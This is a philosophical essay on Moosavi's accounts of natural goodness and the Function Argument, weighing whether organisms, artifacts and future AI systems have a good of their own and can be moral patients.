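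The account has more trouble when an animal lacks more of its parts. Moosavi grants in a footnote that night vision would not be a good for a tiger that lacked every part that distinctively contributes to it. A slightly damaged tiger can therefore count as defective in its night vision when a badly damaged one does not. Moosavi could answer that the badly damaged tiger still has defects elsewhere, because the rest of its body still works towards catching prey and it catches less. This answer works only if enough of the animal is intact to show what its parts are for.

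The modal-explanatory account thus makes the rest of the body the standard for a part. Moosavi objected to this kind of standard in 2019 because other parts may be defective too. The new account has the advantage of starting from some assumed goods, but a good as general as survival does not determine how many legs a particular goat should have.

Moosavi's contrast between Hopper and an ordinary goat shows the difficulty. In Moosavi's view, a goat that loses two legs in an accident, or is born without them and never adjusts, is defective because its body still perseveres towards having four. It is hard to say which part of the goat does this. The definition requires something in the goat to be a means to having four legs, and its spine and shoulders would help it walk on four legs but do not help produce them. The processes that build legs in an embryo might qualify, but Hopper may have had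 much the same processes, since its anatomy involved little or no genetic change. Hopper was also once a newborn that had not yet adjusted, which suggests that its missing legs were a defect at first and later stopped being one.

Moosavi leaves open how to interpret the "if" in the first condition. On David Lewis's theory, for example, we would consider the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the tiger can see in the dark. For a badly damaged animal, it may be hard to decide which worlds those are without thinking about what tigers are usually like. The account can therefore do without a species norm in many ordinary cases, but probably not in all of them.

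### Disability and moral character

Moosavi thinks it is an advantage of the account that human beings could have different forms. Scott Woodcock objected that Foot's view makes the lack of any typical human ability a defect. Elizabeth Barnes argues that a disability is a difference that does not in itself make a person worse off. Moosavi describes someone deaf from birth who is happy to be deaf and enjoys goods that hearing people miss, such as having a signed language as a first language. On the natural-historical account, this person is defective because "humans have a sense of hearing." Moosavi says only that deafness need not be a defect on the modal-explanatory account, since a person's life could in principle be arranged so that it is not.

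It is unclear how often this would help. Many deaf people have eardrums and middle-ear bones that still carry vibrations towards the inner ear, and these parts seem to work towards hearing. If so, their deafness would be a defect, while the deafness of someone who lacked all the relevant parts would not. Barnes's view does not depend on anatomy in this way.

For ethics, the more serious question is whether moral standards could also differ from person to person. A student essay, *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism in light of the modal explanatory account*, argues that Moosavi avoids anti-individualism but risks a kind of moral relativism. Psychopathy is an example of how this might happen. If nothing in a psychopath works towards empathy, then by the reasoning in Moosavi's footnote, empathy is not a good that the psychopath lacks. That would conflict with the 2019 paper's suggestion that a lack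 of empathy may be a failure to function properly. Moosavi could reply that a psychopath still acts for reasons, and that the capacity to do so works towards acting on good ones. Everyone with that capacity would then share a standard, but it would come from the capacity rather than from the human life-form, as it did for Foot.

Like Moosavi, Ho rejects the species standard, but Ho holds that a living thing's only end is to survive, and uses this to defend egoism. Moosavi's definition does not have that consequence, because it allows natural goods to support one another in a cycle that need not lead to survival. Moosavi suggests that human virtues could form such a cycle. But suspicion, secrecy and deceit can support one another too. The definition excludes them by requiring every member of the cycle to be good, but it does not say which traits are good, so here too some goods must be assumed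 at the start.

### What independence requires

A carburettor meets the first half of Walsh's test, since it mixes air and fuel in the right ratio under many conditions. The mixing is a means to burning the fuel, which moves the car. The car's movement counts as an end only because people want to travel, so the full explanation refers to their goods. A tiger, by contrast, runs fast to catch prey, and catches prey to eat and survive, so the explanation can stop with the tiger's own goods.

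The condition concerns what a feature is for, not how it came about. Breeders may have produced an animal for their own purposes, and those purposes may be part of what caused it to have the legs it has, but its legs can still be for walking, and walking can still be good for the animal. So the fact that something was produced for someone else's purposes does not show that it lacks a good of its own.

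Something can be independent of other people's interests without having a good of its own. A stone swinging from a root serves nobody and returns to rest, but nothing is good for it. To have a good of its own, a thing must have ends whose achievement is good, and those ends must not owe their status to anyone else's ends.

Moosavi's wording may exclude too much, however. Independence in the natural-historical account meant that the facts about a life-form did not depend on anyone's judgments, whereas in the new account it means that an explanation does not depend on the goods of any other entity. A mother's milk is for feeding her young, and benevolence is for helping other people, so explaining either seems to involve someone else's good. Moosavi could say that reproduction is one of the mother's own goods and that helping others is part of a human being's living well. A sterile worker ant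 that raises the queen's young is a harder case, because it does not reproduce and so its work cannot serve its own reproduction. The condition is more plausible if it excludes only derivative ends, which count as ends solely because they serve the ends of another entity. Benevolence can then be good for the person who has it even though it aims at someone else's good.

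## Whether artifacts and intelligent machines have a good of their own

The distinction between a thing's own ends and derivative ones also matters to a dispute in environmental ethics. Biocentrists hold that every living thing, even a tree or a fungus, is morally considerable because it has a good of its own. Sentientists reply that only a being that can suffer or enjoy things has one. On their view, someone who says that acid is bad for a maple is speaking metaphorically or projecting human interests onto the tree. In *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests* (*Synthese*, May 2024), Moosavi examines the biocentrists' main answer and asks whether it would also imply that machines have interests.

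### The problem of scope

The Function Argument starts from the claim that all living things are goal-directed, functionally organized systems, and concludes that they all have a good of their own. A tree's roots, for example, have the function of absorbing water and nutrients. Watering the tree helps them do this, so it is good for the tree, whatever people want from it.

But a chef's knife is functionally organized too. Its curved blade lets it rock back and forth, and its edge is sharp enough for fine cuts. If functional organization is enough for having interests, the knife has them. When people say that washing a knife by hand is good for it, they usually mean only that it keeps the knife working well. Many critics of biocentrism have treated the implication that artifacts have interests, known as the problem of scope, as a refutation of the argument.

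Biocentrists have looked for a relevant difference between organisms and artifacts. Gary Varner proposed that the difference is natural selection, which produced organisms but not artifacts. Moosavi objects that he does not explain why this should affect whether something has a good. Varner's proposal would also deny interests to synthetic organisms, which biologists design and engineer much as people design artifacts. Paul Taylor suggested instead that a machine's goals derive from human purposes, whereas a living thing's goals are original.

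John Basl and Ronald Sandler replied that Taylor's distinction does not separate the two groups. They considered two possible meanings of "derivative". Something is use-derivative if it exists only because it serves someone else's purposes. It is explanatorily derivative if we can explain its ends only by mentioning someone else's intentions. Basl (2014), in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, gives an example of each. Corn exists because people want to use it, but a drought is bad for a field of corn even if the farmer has abandoned it. If a father strongly influences his child's choice of career, a promotion still benefits the child.

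### Basl's case for machine interests

Basl accepts that artifacts have interests. His book *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019) bases the interests of nonsentient organisms on two definitions:

- **Interests.** Something is good for the organism if and only if it promotes one of the organism's ends, and bad for it if and only if it frustrates one.
- **Ends.** The organism has an end if and only if its ancestors underwent selection for that end at the level of individual organisms.

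For machines, designers' intentions take the place of natural selection. In the 2014 paper, Basl calls interests of this kind "teleo interests" and argues that if nonsentient organisms have them, so do machines without consciousness.

Basl does not think anyone needs to worry about these interests, and he concludes that "you may recycle your computers with impunity." People mostly use machines for what the machines are designed to do, so conflicts are rare. When a conflict does arise, Basl thinks that psychological interests, which depend on attitudes such as desires, take precedence. For example, someone who doesn't want children may impair their own ability to reproduce, and biologists may grow and then destroy a million trees to learn something important about the origins of plant life, provided that this does no other harm.

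The tree example shows at most that human curiosity can outweigh the trees' interests, not that those interests count for nothing. In the 2019 book, Basl makes the stronger claim that teleo interests generally have no moral significance, so biocentrists are wrong about plants as well as machines. He imagines the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy her remaining artifacts before she dies, and judges that she has no obligation to spare them. Moosavi agrees, but points out that we would expect the same if artifacts had no interests at all. Basl could reply that interests matter morally only when their owner can care about them. This is coherent, but it gives up most of what biocentrists wanted from the idea of interests.

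### From functions to ends, and from ends to interests

Basl argues that a part with a function has an end, and that an organism with an end benefits from achieving it. Moosavi finds both steps plausible for organisms but denies that a history of selection can justify them.

Basl defends the first step by saying that if selection favoured hearts because they circulate blood, then circulating blood explains why hearts are there. Moosavi answers with two examples from Mark Bedau. A stick floating down a river brushes against a rock, and the backwash it creates pins it there. The backwash explains why the stick stays, but the stick is not there in order to create the backwash. The stick has no history of selection, but in the second example, some clay crystals replicate in a way that meets the conditions for natural selection. We still don't regard this as a reason to ascribe ends to them.

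These examples damage Varner's position more than Basl's, because Varner wanted to limit interests to living things. Basl already accepts that knives have interests, so he could accept that crystals have them too. Moosavi's objection to the second step is harder for him to avoid, because it concerns who benefits when something achieves an end. My eyes are for seeing, but I am the one who benefits. The purpose of an exercise routine may be to make someone fitter, but the routine doesn't benefit. A heart pumps blood to supply the body, and although this also keeps the heart alive, it doesn't follow that the heart has interests.

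Basl can say that his definition of ends applies only to whole organisms. But he extends the same reasoning to machines, so he needs to explain why it covers a car and not a heart. The history of selection doesn't explain the difference, since selection shaped hearts as well as the animals that have them.

Moosavi traces both problems to reductionism about functions. Basl infers what is good for something from descriptive facts about the past. But even if a trait's past effects explain why it exists now, it does not follow that those effects are good for anyone.

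Moosavi makes the same objection to the reductionist form of the organizational account. A heart's contribution to maintaining the body is a benefit only if maintaining the body is good. This objection is consistent with Moosavi's 2019 paper, which relied on the organizational account but added the condition that the self-maintaining system must benefit. Holm and Hoffmann had considered the version without that condition as a basis for the Function Argument, and the 2024 paper rejects that version.

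### The rebuilt argument

Moosavi's alternative starts from the value-based account of functions and has four premises:

1. Living organisms are goal-directed, functionally organized systems.
2. To ascribe a function is to presuppose a beneficiary, an entity that has a good of its own and benefits when the function succeeds.
3. At least some functions of an organism's parts do not depend on the ends or interests of anything outside the organism.
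4. The beneficiary of those functions must therefore be the organism itself.

It follows that all living organisms have a good of their own. On this version, functions are evidence that a thing already has interests rather than the source of those interests.

This makes the argument look circular, because it derives interests from a concept of function that already includes them. Moosavi gives two replies. Philosophers of biology debate the value-based account largely without referring to the moral status of plants, so there can be independent reasons to accept it. And the second premise is only that someone or something benefits, so showing that the organism is the beneficiary takes a further argument. These replies show that the argument is not circular, but a sentientist can still avoid the conclusion by adopting a reductionist account of function.

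The second premise is also stronger than it needs to be. Moosavi notes that many philosophers of biology now accept several concepts of function, and perhaps only some of them presuppose a beneficiary. The argument would still work if some functions that presuppose a beneficiary did not depend on anything outside the organism. A heart's contribution to keeping its body alive is a good candidate.

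The step to the fourth premise has a gap, because something can be inside an organism without being the organism. Someone who accepted FitzPatrick's gene-centred picture could say that genes are the beneficiaries. Moosavi would have to reply that biologists also ascribe functions that concern maintaining the whole organism, so the 2024 argument still depends on the 2019 argument.

### Cars and Merino sheep

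Moosavi uses the idea of a beneficiary to repair Taylor's distinction. A car can transport people, make noise and pollute the air, but only transport is its function, partly because people find transport useful and think of cars as being for that purpose. That makes transport a derivative end, but it doesn't mean that each user decides what a car is for. For example, a driver who uses a car to intimidate cyclists does not make intimidation its function.

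The ends of an organism's parts are derivative in the same way. Pumping blood counts as an end of the heart because it serves the organism's ends, such as maintaining itself and developing. The organism's own ends do not depend on serving anything else, so a dog has the end of surviving whether or not anyone else benefits.

This kind of dependence differs from both kinds that Basl and Sandler considered, because it does not concern how something came to exist or how it acquired its capacities. For example, people bred Merino sheep to have long wool suited to making textiles, so producing such wool is a derivative end. But the sheep's legs and hearts serve the sheep's own ends, and would have the same functions if people lost interest in wool. The same is true of a synthetic organism, even if a biologist designed every part of it.

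Moosavi imagines a car that pops into existence in a world without people. It could do everything an ordinary car does, but it would not be supposed to do any of it, and breaking down would not be a failure. This example does not count against Basl, though, because the car was never designed and so would have no ends on his account either. An ordinary car that outlasts the last person is a better test. Basl would say that rust is bad for it, just as drought is bad for the abandoned corn. On Moosavi's account, the car's ends depended on the people who made and used it, so rust is not bad for the car itself. Moosavi's answer seems more plausible, though it is unlikely to persuade Basl, who already accepts that his view is counterintuitive.

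Moosavi also cites the philosopher Daniel Nicholson's observation that we ascribe functions to whole artifacts as well as to their parts, but only to the parts of organisms, unless the organism is also an artifact. Moosavi's account explains this by holding that a function benefits something other than the thing that has it. But the pattern may have exceptions, since some organizational theorists apply their theory to ecosystems, where a whole organism could have a function.

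### Machines whose ends do not depend on ours

Moosavi concedes that the Function Argument cannot establish by itself which entities have interests or what those interests are. It shows only what we commit ourselves to when we ascribe functions. So it removes one reason for thinking machines have interests, without proving that they have none.

The same limit applies to Moosavi's suggestion that the argument also excludes flames, hurricanes and ecosystems. A car's functions have a beneficiary outside the car, but a hurricane serves nobody, so the argument can exclude it only on the assumption, which may well be true, that its parts have no functions.

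The paper does not discuss machines whose ends are independent of ours, but its premises have implications for them. Suppose a robot gathers its own power, replaces its worn parts and builds others like itself, long after its makers have died. An engineer finds it and says that one of its pumps is malfunctioning. If this is literally true, and the pump's function does not depend on what anyone wants from the robot, Moosavi's reasoning implies that the robot has a good of its own. It would not matter that people built the first one, just as it does not matter that people bred Merino sheep. But someone else could compare the robot to a flame, which maintains itself but has no good of its own. The Function Argument could not settle their disagreement, which is about whether the pump has a function at all.

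Some philosophers and biologists emphasize where a machine's goals come from. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, contrast a bacterium, which adjusts its behaviour to survive, with AI systems that optimize outcomes their designers specified. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, also hold that machines' apparent agency comes from the people who made them. If the point is only that people caused machines to have their goals, Basl and Sandler's example of the child answers it. A stronger claim would be that an AI system's objectives count as ends only because people want the results.

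That claim would not cover a system that persistently pursued something nobody wanted. Its goal could not get its status as an end from human ends, so it would be either the system's own end or no real end at all. The system's behaviour would not be enough to show which, because a marble also keeps returning to the bottom of a bowl. We would need to know whether reaching the goal was good for the system, and the Function Argument gives us no way to find out.

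### The 2023 article and interests from other sources

Moosavi had already asked in a 2023 article whether intelligent machines will become moral patients, beings that matter morally for their own sake. This account of the article relies on a footnote in Bales's *Against Willing Servitude* (2024). According to Bales, Moosavi argues that there is no reason to think future AI systems will have moral status, but sets aside the systems with the strongest claim to it, those with "the full range of human mental capacities, including phenomenal consciousness". Bales doubts that we can confidently rule out such systems in the long run, and reports that Moosavi acknowledges this. He also thinks the argument depends on disputable assumptions about moral status. Bales does not mention biological functions in the footnote, so it gives no reason to think the article relies on the same framework as the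 2024 paper.

Consciousness could give a machine interests that are independent of its functions. Basl (2014) argues that a machine that could experience only colours, and had no attitude towards them, would have no psychological interests. The same would be true of a being that felt the sensations we call painful but could not mind them. If it did mind them, it would have an interest in avoiding them, even if every function of its parts served its owner.

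Bales writes about an AI system designed to want nothing except to serve people. He calls its particular goals derivative, since it wants to vacuum only because someone wants a clean room. Moosavi means something different by derivative ends. A devoted servant's desires may all concern an employer's wishes, but they are still the servant's own. If a machine could really want to serve, getting what it wanted might be good for it, even if everything it did was for someone else.

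It is less clear whether a machine could want anything without being conscious. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen sets out an argument that it could. On one influential theory, people's lives go better when their desires are satisfied. If a being without consciousness could have desires, it could therefore benefit or be harmed, and would deserve some moral concern. Mogensen does not quite accept this simple version. If wanting something only means being motivated to bring it about, a company may have desires too, and someone who reluctantly attends a dull meeting is doing what they most want to do. He thinks the desires that matter for welfare probably involve emotion.

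Mogensen therefore asks whether there can be unconscious emotions. He describes a driver whose steering fails at 60 miles per hour, and who is so intent on stopping the car that they may realize only afterwards how terrified they were. He does not think such cases are decisive. His interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, points out that an unconscious emotion in someone who is usually conscious is different from an emotion in something that could never be conscious. This is a serious objection to using the driver as evidence about machines.

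In *Agential value*, Delon argues more directly that agency is enough for some morally significant interests, even without sentience. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) describes the view that agency is enough for moral patienthood as more controversial than the view that consciousness is enough, but advises against dismissing it. Formosa and colleagues think consciousness is necessary, because a moral patient must be able to register consciously that something has promoted or frustrated its interests. They admit that this needs more defence than they give it. Given Moosavi's distinction, Delon would need to show that success is good for the agent itself, since an agent might pursue ends that count as ends only because they serve someone else.

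Mogensen argues in *Once More Without Feeling* that moral status does not depend on welfare, because an agent's autonomy can merit respect even if nothing is good or bad for it. Moosavi treats having a good of one's own as at best necessary for being morally considerable. If Mogensen is right, it is not necessary, and a machine without interests could still have a claim to respect.
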